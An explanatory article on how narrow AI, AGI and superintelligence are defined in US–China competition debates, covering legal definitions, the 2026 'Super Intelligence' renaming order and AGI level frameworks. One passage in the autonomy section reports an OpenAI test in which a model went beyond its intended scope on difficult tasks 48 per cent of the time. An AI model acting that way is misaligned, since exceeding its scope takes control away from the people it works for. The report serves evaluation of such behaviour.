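# Narrow AI and Artificial General Intelligence in Debates about AI Competition

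## What narrow AI, AGI and an AI race are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of computer science and also the name for the programs it produces, such as those that translate, recognise faces, play chess, steer cars or write other programs. Governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength, and the two most important to its development, the United States and China, regard each other as the chief rival. Politicians and analysts therefore keep asking which country leads in AI, but they often mean different things by "leads". Some mean using the best specialised systems in factories, vehicles, hospitals and armed forces, while others mean being closest to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

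Those can be different countries. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, according to the industry figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Li (2026), in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*, put the United States second, with nearly 38,500. The order is reversed for the most capable chatbots and agents. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found at the start of 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

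Both measures are imperfect. Many factory robots repeat a programmed motion and contain no real AI, so a robot count shows where AI could be used more than where it already is. Surveys of AI use suggest similar adoption in the two regions. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 56 per cent of organisations in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America used AI. The better evidence for a Chinese lead is limited to machinery. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, summarises a study by the research organisation RAND, which found American developers concentrated in software, health care, science and cybersecurity, and Chinese ones in robotics, self-driving, manufacturing, transport and energy. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, cites work by Murdick and colleagues showing that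 which nation appears to be ahead in research output depends partly on how "AI research" is defined.

### The terms

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, and it cannot do others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. A narrow system can still outperform people at its task. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any human scientist, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* classes both it and Deep Blue as a narrow kind of superhuman intelligence.

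General-purpose AI is a model or system that can be used for many different tasks, whether or not it reaches human level at them. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, find a bug in a program and summarise a contract. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models lose the label quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

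AGI has no agreed test, and definitions of it differ. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines it as human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the level of human experts, a much higher standard, since most people are not experts in most things. No undisputed example of AGI exists, and R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that one could argue a form of it had already arrived.

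Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and here there is no candidate at all. Those who expect it usually expect it to come out of AGI. A system as good as human experts at AI research could improve its own algorithms, the improved system could improve them again, and so on, a process known as recursive self-improvement. (Since September 2026 the US executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence", with capitals, as its official name for everything that US law defines as AI, a far wider category.)

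The terms "narrow AI" and "AGI" involve both breadth, the range of tasks a system can take on, and skill, how well it does them. Deep Blue played chess extremely well but could do nothing else. A general-purpose model can take on many tasks, but its skill varies from one to another. AGI requires both breadth and skill. People can easily confuse the two and take a superhuman result in one domain for a step towards AGI when it may not be one.

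Many narrow products also run on general-purpose AI. According to the RAND study that Zhou summarises, only about a fifth of the AI companies in either country build foundation models (the large models on which other products rest), and most of the rest sell products for a particular task or industry. Some of these products still depend on a foundation model. Brookings notes, for example, that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A country can therefore concentrate on applications without choosing narrow AI, and analysts who treat the two as the same overlook the models that the applications run on.

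### Where the words came from

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a request for research funding, brought the phrase "artificial intelligence" into circulation. It proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. The project was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

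That was a general ambition, close to what people now call AGI. The field's successes over the following decades came mostly from programs that did one thing, so people needed another name for the original goal, and for a while they used "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had introduced the contrast between weak and strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) with a different meaning. Weak AI treated the computer as a tool for studying the mind, while strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Later writers used "weak" for narrow systems and "strong" for human-level ones, which left it unclear whether a strong AI had to be conscious or merely capable. The usual definitions of AGI avoid this problem by mentioning only what a system can do.

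The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. So the term was about competition between states from the beginning, and its first definition was more practical than many later ones.

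Gubrud's use of the term did not popularize it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he was looking for a book title some years later when Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found the company DeepMind, suggested “artificial general intelligence”. Goertzel did not much like the term but preferred it to the alternatives. Someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use to him only after the book had spread the term among AI researchers.

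### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest general-purpose models now work as agents that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human guidance. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous theorems that had been open for decades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, recorded rapid gains in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025, and warned that models were outpacing the tests meant to measure them. Performance is still uneven. A model that can solve a hard problem in mathematics may confidently misstate a simple fact, and good test scores do not guarantee that a business can rely on the model unsupervised. Stanford HAI also found that, because the top models were so close in ability, competition was shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness in real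 work. All of these systems are general-purpose AI, but whether the best of them amount to AGI remains disputed, partly because their performance is uneven.

### The competitors

The competitors are the US and Chinese governments and a few dozen companies, which build the models. The US government influences the race mostly from outside, chiefly through its restrictions since 2022 on China's purchases of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Private investment drives the American industry. State planning plays a larger role in China, which has had a national AI plan since 2017 and more recently introduced the "AI Plus" initiative to promote the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and research.

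*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three American companies founded to build AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and several American technology giants that began building them later, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul writes that, in practice, the competition at the frontier is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The Chinese list is longer and includes some unexpected companies. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan have their own models, as do Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime. Xiaomi, which makes over a hundred consumer products, joined them in 2025. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, having trained it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model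 was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Gul argues that different companies may pull ahead in different areas, as ByteDance has with Seedance, one of the most capable video generators. Observers may therefore be mistaken, in Gul's view, to wait for one Chinese company to overtake the American leaders on every measure. The forecast is plausible, and it again shows the ambiguity of leading in AI, since a real lead in video generation is little evidence of who is nearest to AGI.

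The two industries also distribute their models differently. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The top American models are mostly closed, and customers pay for access to a system that stays on the company's computers.

### What "race" means

An AI race is a description of this competition as a contest to be first. It is the normal language of US policy. President Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 had the title "Winning the Race", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". ("Arms race" properly describes military competition, which is only part of what Burgum was talking about.)

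People disagree about what the goal of the AI race is. The policy researcher Lennart Heim, quoted by Ostrovsky (2026) in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, says that companies and governments might be racing to deploy AI across the economy, build robots, or create AGI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a January 2026 essay, argues that there is no single finish line or winner because the United States and China are on different paths. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, likewise told the institution's podcast that the idea of a race "flattens everything". In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI as a tool to strengthen many industries, rather than to build AGI.

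How much a lead matters depends on what counts as winning. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in September, in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the contest is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through economies, armies and countries after its invention, then six months is minor. A factory that installs a good inspection system six months late loses six months of savings, and a country that invents a technology but adopts it slowly may gain less than one that copies it and adopts it quickly. Edelman said on the same podcast as Chan that diffusion is "where the power actually lies".

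If the race is for AGI, and recursive self-improvement works as its proponents expect, the first-mover advantage (the benefit of having a technology before one's rivals) could grow into a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. A six-month lead might then be enough to decide the race permanently. The Dispatch attributes the start of the race for AGI to the fear that whoever gets there first could gain a permanent advantage. Nobody has shown that recursive self-improvement would work this way, and much of the disagreement over AI policy is about how seriously to take the possibility.

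### Norms and treaties

Rivals can still agree on limits, for example through treaties or norms. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once they have consented to it, usually by ratification. A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. Norms can grow out of habit, public declarations or company pledges, and the main consequences of breaking them are a damaged reputation and worse treatment by others. Companies cannot normally join treaties, but they can follow norms, which matters because companies build AI.

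Nuclear weapons are subject to both a norm and a law. No state has used one in war since 1945, and this restraint is a norm because no treaty binds the nuclear-armed states never to do so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is law, and it had to specify exactly whom each obligation covered. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A norm can survive some vagueness about its subject, but a treaty on AGI would need a definition nearly as precise as this one, and the United States and China have not agreed on one.

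## What governments count as AI

A law or treaty about AGI would have to build on the definitions of AI that governments already use, and none of the main ones separates narrow AI from AGI. The three that matter most come from US federal law, the European Union's AI Act, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Congress took its wording almost unchanged from the OECD's first definition, published in 2019. The OECD rewrote that definition in November 2023, and the EU adopted the new version with small changes in 2024.

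### The three definitions

The American definition is in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. It comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to the legislative history in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards human-defined objectives and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Under the definition, such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn these perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

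Lawyers could argue about whether that second sentence adds conditions that every AI system has to meet or only describes what AI systems usually do. Summaries tend to leave it out, including Giella's (2026) *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* and the law firm Wiley's (2026) *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. This matters because the first sentence alone covers some very simple machines.

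In 2023 the OECD made three substantive changes to its definition of an AI system. It dropped the requirement that objectives be "human-defined" and allowed them to be explicit or implicit, since a system that learns from examples may have an objective that nobody wrote down. It added "content" to the list of outputs, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the definition clearly covers programs that write text or draw pictures. It also required that a system infer from its input how to generate its outputs. The OECD adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment, so a system with little of either can still count as AI.

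Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act repeats nearly all of this. An AI system is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and "may" adapt after deployment, so one that never changes can still qualify. The Act's preamble, which explains what the EU means by inference, excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. It names two ways to build a system that infers: machine learning, and logic-based methods that reason from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition, which do not bind the courts, list the kinds of software it considers too simple to count.

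None of the three definitions mentions how many tasks a system can do or how it compares with a person. A spam filter is AI under all of them, because it has learned from past messages to predict which new ones are junk. AGI would be AI too. (The EU Act does have a separate category for general-purpose AI models, with duties of its own, but that is a category within AI.)

The US statute refers to human-defined objectives, which fits superintelligence awkwardly, because many people who worry about superintelligence fear that it would have objectives of its own. Such a system would probably still fall under the statute, which requires only that a system "can" work towards objectives that humans give it. The OECD and EU wording avoids the problem.

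China's 2023 rules for generative AI services instead define the technology by its output, as models and related techniques that can generate text, images, audio, video and similar content. This definition covers most chatbots but not most factory inspection systems. It, too, has no criterion for human-level ability.

### Five test cases

A mechanical thermostat switches a boiler on and off to keep a real room at a temperature that a person has set, say 20 degrees. If switching a boiler on counts as a decision, the thermostat meets every element in the first sentence of the US definition. It fails only the second sentence, because it builds no model of the room. Under the OECD and EU definitions, the deciding element is inference, and the thermostat infers nothing because it applies a rule that the manufacturer fixed in advance. A "smart" thermostat that learns when a household comes home,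 and predicts how long the house will take to warm up, has a good claim to be AI under all three definitions.

Chess programs are harder to classify. Deep Blue, the 1997 champion, searched through huge numbers of possible positions and scored them with a formula built largely by hand. It probably counts as AI under the US statute, since it took in the position, analysed it automatically and chose a move. Whether it counts in the EU depends on whether this kind of search is inference, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it is not. They exclude "classical heuristics" from the definition, and their example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions by a rule of thumb. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble, which accepts logic-based methods as AI. If the guidelines are right, Deep Blue is not AI under EU law, even though it is the standard example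 of narrow AI. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, learned chess by playing against itself and is AI under every definition.

Like the thermostat, a spreadsheet formula that adds up a column meets none of the definitions, because a person wrote the rule and the machine applies it. The forecasting function in the same spreadsheet is harder to classify. It fits a straight line to past figures, which is a very simple form of machine learning, and extends the line to predict next month's sales. A literal reader of the US statute could say that the function has a model and makes inferences from it. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that methods such as linear regression can infer, but excludes them when they do not go beyond "basic data processing". That phrase comes from the preamble and does not appear in Article 3(1), so the exclusion is a judgment about how much inference is enough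 to count as AI.

Target recognition software on a drone is easier to classify as AI. It has learned from labelled images to tell a tank from a lorry, and its output is a prediction about what the camera is showing. It counts as AI even if a human operator makes the final decision to fire, because all three definitions cover predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. Most such systems meet the legal definition of AI but are not regulated by the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

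A chatbot such as ChatGPT is AI under all three definitions. The OECD and EU definitions name content as an output. The US definition does not, so a lawyer would have to argue that the underlying model predicts the next piece of text, or that its answers often amount to recommendations. Either argument should succeed. An old-fashioned customer-service bot that matches keywords to a script would not count as AI under the EU definition, because people wrote all its rules.

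Most of these cases depend on whether the system performs inference, which concerns how it works rather than how good it is. Deep Blue may fall outside the European definition even though it beat the best chess player in the world, while a chatbot that cannot reliably count the letters in a word is covered. The definitions therefore do not consider breadth or skill, the two things that separate narrow AI from AGI. This suits consumer protection quite well, because a crude learned system that screens job applicants can do real harm. However, it is of little help to anyone who wants to know which country leads or to restrict only the most powerful systems.

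### Definitions by function and by comparison with people

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI researchers about their understanding of the term and compared the answers with definitions in published policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions that emphasise a system's technical functions, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking or behaviour. The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, draws a similar, older distinction between definitions that measure a machine against people and those that measure it against an ideal of rational thought or action.

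Krafft and colleagues argued that the difference affects regulation. Functional definitions cover systems people already use, such as those that rank job applicants or recommend videos. Definitions that require something human-like fit hypothetical future machines better, and a government that adopts one may worry about those machines and neglect the harm that existing systems do. This is plausible, but a survey and a set of documents cannot show that any government neglected that harm because of its definition.

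US law contains both types of definition. The defence authorisation act for 2019 has a five-part definition that includes systems "designed to think or act like a human" and systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or learning. Section 9401(3), passed about two years later, does not compare AI to humans, and neither do the OECD and EU definitions. On this point, legal definitions have moved closer to those of researchers since Krafft and colleagues collected their material.

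Another weakness of the comparison with people is that people change their minds about what needs intelligence. Once a machine can do something reliably, they stop calling it AI, a pattern known as the "AI effect". In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time someone got a computer to do a new thing, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it was not really thinking. A popular version, which Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

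Reading printed text was once an AI problem and is now a feature of office scanners. One of the best-known methods for finding the shortest route through a map came from a 1960s project at the Stanford Research Institute to build a robot that could plan its own movements, but few drivers think of their navigation system as an AI product. The Commission's treatment of chess programs looks like an official example of the AI effect, since experts for decades regarded computer chess as a central problem of the field.

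This effect biases debates about competition. Once narrow AI succeeds, people come to see it as ordinary software or machinery, and "AI" comes to mean whatever is newest, currently frontier models. Someone who counts only what people still call AI will underestimate a country whose strength is in older, well-established uses. A definition based on inference is fairly resistant to this bias, because a spam filter still makes inferences even though people no longer find it impressive.

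### The renaming order of September 2026

The AI effect narrows the meaning of "AI" as machines improve. The US government has responded to the same improvement by replacing the term. At the launch of the AI action plan in July 2025, President Trump complained about the name and said that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he then floated "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, polled followers on several alternatives on 19 September 2026, and announced "Super Intelligence" to the United Nations General Assembly three days later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 participants in another online vote preferred "super" to "superior", and that the order cites no other consultation.

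The order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 29 September as number 14434. Its central instruction is that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", to the maximum extent that the law permits. Under the next clause, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting, which could mean anything from editing a website to ignoring a letter. Hendrix quotes the clause in full but gives no official explanation of it.

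The order applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that is not statute. It does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. Congress, the courts, the states and private companies can still say "AI", though several companies have chosen not to. Elon Musk said that SpaceX's AI unit would become SpaceXSI, and Hendrix reports that Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call. A copy of the order that Trump posted online carried his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

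The order defines SI as the technologies and systems "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3). It therefore renames the category without changing what it covers, as Wiley also concludes. Anything that counted as AI under the statute on 28 September counted as SI on 30 September, including spam filters, the drone's target recogniser and quite possibly Deep Blue.

That may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of SI and to consider whether it should replace the present definition of AI. Kratsios could keep the present definition and change only the name. A narrower definition, limited to the most capable systems, would fit the name better but leave open how the law should treat other systems. Wiley says the change could affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act,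 the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for federal AI research and standards. If Congress replaced "AI" with a narrower "SI" in these laws, some programmes that now support work on modest, specialised systems might no longer cover it.

The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026, and no proposal appears to have been published. On 6 December, Giella still gave section 9401(3) as the definition of SI and mentioned no replacement. A draft may have reached the president privately, but it would not change the statute until Congress passed it.

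### The case for the new name

The White House argues that the old name, "artificial intelligence", has become inaccurate. According to the order, which Giella quotes at length, today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. The order describes frontier systems as going beyond imitating or automating particular parts of human intelligence, because they amplify human ingenuity and let people do things in science and medicine that were previously impossible. According to an accompanying fact sheet, as Stanciuc reports it, the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump has said that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

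Some of the criticism of the term "artificial intelligence" is reasonable. "Artificial" can mean either made by people or not genuine, and the second meaning has caused confusion since McCarthy and colleagues used the term in their 1955 funding proposal. The pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing", which was more accurate but much less memorable. A name that suggests imitation also fits the best systems badly, because they no longer just reproduce what people can do and have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find.

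But McCarthy was already aiming for general, self-improving machines in his proposal, so it is doubtful that current systems far exceed what the founders envisioned, at least in their ambitions. The larger problem is that the reasons concern "today's frontier systems", while the definition covers every machine that meets the statute. Even if frontier models deserve a grander name, that doesn't justify giving the same name to a spam filter.

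"Super" also brings back the comparison with people that the newer legal definitions had dropped, because a system is super relative to something, usually the human mind. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out within a day of the UN speech that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate. Even "aspirational" doesn't fit most of what the statute covers, such as spam filters, which nobody hopes to make superintelligent.

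### How others responded

Within a day, California Governor Gavin Newsom responded with an order under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". The press release, Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), called this "declaring the obvious" and quoted Newsom joking that super intelligence was clearly not coming from the White House. Giella describes the two orders as directly contradictory, which is true politically but not legally, because one binds federal agencies and the other binds state agencies.

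The different terms create practical difficulties for people who deal with both governments. On the day Newsom signed the order, he also signed laws that stop employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers and that limit AI in health care. A company operating in California now has to comply with state rules about "AI" while reading federal guidance about "SI". Wiley warns that the federal term also diverges from international standards, industry practice and companies' own compliance programmes. Careful lawyers can manage this because the federal definition has not changed, but they will need a note in every document saying that the two terms mean the same thing.

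Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected on 1 December to calling artificial intelligence "SI". He guaranteed that from next year Congress would use the name only for a frontier large language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or is close to it. A single member cannot guarantee what Congress will do, but Lieu's usage would at least reserve the name for the systems that the White House's reasons describe. The word "close" is a weakness, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence, let alone for being close to it. Any developer of a leading model could therefore claim the name, or deny that its model qualifies if the name brought regulation.

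Trump has treated the name as a matter of loyalty. Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reports that on 8 October the president declared anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY" while the White House was still using the term. In November Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, corrected a reporter's "AI" to "SI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights, though Hendrix says Mullin may have been joking.

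Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, lists several lapses from the first weeks:

- The Pentagon announced an initiative called Project Meridian in the old terminology a day after the order.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview on 3 October.
- Recent press releases from the Department of Health and Human Services showed no sign of the new language.
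- The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence", as one uncapitalised word, which is the established name for something else.

Some of the mixed usage was an ordinary part of the transition. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. But agencies were still mixing the terms in December. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, described it as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their names. Project names are hard to change, and one of these projects, AXIS, would lose its acronym if it were renamed.

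### What one name for everything loses

The old name, "AI", was already very broad. It covered both a spam filter and a hypothetical superhuman system long before September 2026, and much of the confusion about who leads in AI comes from that breadth. The order removed the separate word for the most extreme case. Previously a speaker could say "AI" for the whole field and "superintelligence" for that case alone. In federal documents the names for the two now differ only by a space and two capital letters, and they sound the same in speech.

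In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Superintelligence in the established sense does not exist yet, but a reader who learned the word from federal websites could think he wants to ban fraud detection, mammogram readers and machine translation. Supporters will have to explain that they do not mean this, and opponents will find it easy to misrepresent them.

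The same ambiguity can make a product sound better than it is. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked contractors for "SI-powered" systems to monitor detention centres, according to Newsroom America. The phrase could describe a frontier model or a camera that uses a small learned classifier to detect movement after dark. "AI-powered" was just as vague, but "SI-powered" also implies that the system is smarter than the guards. The new name encourages officials who buy or rely on such systems to expect few mistakes, when they need to know how often mistakes actually happen.

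The new vocabulary confuses claims about rivalry most. Hendrix quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," and adding that there would probably be no second place. If the term here means superintelligence, one can at least argue that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. If it means SI as the order defines it, the claim is almost certainly false, since a country that comes second in medical imaging can still buy or copy the leader's products. A speaker can now defend a claim about SI with reasons that were meant for superintelligence, perhaps without noticing.

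"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" both naturally translate into Chinese as 超级智能, since Chinese has no capital letters. In a US–China dialogue that uses the new name, officials will have to establish which of the two they are discussing.

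## Where narrow AI ends and AGI begins

The legal definitions of AI don't cover breadth or skill, so none of them can mark the point where narrow AI becomes AGI. Researchers and companies have tried to mark it in many ways. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Even when the term is AGI, the same machine often qualifies under some definitions but not others. One reason is that "narrow" and "general" sound like two ends of a single scale, while people who use the words usually mean some mixture of breadth, skill and autonomy.

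### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Breadth and skill do not always occur together. Deep Blue had great skill but almost no breadth. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the first large language models as general even though they could barely produce coherent text.

Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person directing it, varies separately from generality and performance. Drone software that distinguishes tanks from lorries has little autonomy if it only highlights targets for an operator and a great deal if an army lets it fire by itself, but it is equally narrow and accurate in both cases. A car that could drive itself anywhere would also be narrow and highly autonomous. A chatbot from 2023 could discuss almost anything, often badly, but it did nothing until somebody typed a message.

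In the Google DeepMind paper *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, at Level 2 a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at Level 3 an equal collaborator. At Level 4 the AI leads while a person gives feedback, and at Level 5 it works alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose which to use. The paper's examples are debatable. It lists protein folding under Level 4, but a biologist who submits a sequence and gets back a predicted structure is still running the project, which sounds more like Level 2.

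A skilled system may still be unfit to work alone if it doesn't stop and ask when it should. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their intended scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, never did so in the test. Measuring skill alone would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a skilled model.

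### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a level on all three scales: autonomy ("highly autonomous"), skill ("outperform humans") and breadth ("most economically valuable work").

This definition is demanding because a system that only equalled people would not meet it. It also appeals to people interested in rivalry between states, since a country with a system that met it could expect to become much richer, whether or not psychologists considered the system intelligent.

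OpenAI's definition is hard to measure against. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Much valuable work is physical, so the definition, taken literally, would require excellent robots, although Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. They also pointed out that economic value depends on deployment. A system might be able to do a job but be kept from it by law or by customers. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, though they may show up indirectly in the earnings of a good novelist or chief executive.

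When machines make a kind of work very cheap, that work becomes less valuable and people move to other work. A successful AI system would therefore keep changing the list of tasks on which the charter requires it to outperform people.

### The grid of levels

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions, including the charter's, and concluded that AGI should not be a single finishing line. They proposed a grid. Its two columns are narrow and general, and its rows are levels of performance:

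- Level 1, Emerging, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Level 2, Competent, is at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Level 3, Expert, reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, Exceptional, reaches the 99th percentile. (The paper originally called this level "Virtuoso".)
- Level 5, Superhuman, outperforms everyone.

A general system's level is the highest it reaches on most cognitive tasks. It does not have to do physical work, but it does need what the paper calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and recognising when it needs help. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level they thought best matched most earlier ideas of AGI. They matched the charter's definition to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. Two people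 can therefore both use "AGI" correctly and mean very different machines.

The grid lists the best chatbots of 2023 twice, as Emerging AGI across all tasks and as Competent Narrow AI for a subset of tasks such as short essays and simple coding. The second entry is odd because the main feature of these systems is that they are not limited to those tasks. The "narrow" column can therefore describe either a whole system or only the abilities someone has chosen to measure.

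Morris and colleagues also use a demanding comparison group. They compare a system's English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. If the same rule were applied to law, programming, medicine and translation, a system would need the median practitioner's ability in each, which no human has. Competent AGI would therefore have a far wider range of skills than any person, though the term may suggest average human ability.

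The paper did not say which tasks belong on the test or what share of them a system must pass, though its authors expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It finds that existing tests do not cover all of these abilities and lack robust comparisons with people.

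### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* by attaching a numerical score to their definition. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based the score on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which intelligence test results tend to go together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten components, each worth 10 points, and graded two OpenAI models.

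| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
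| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

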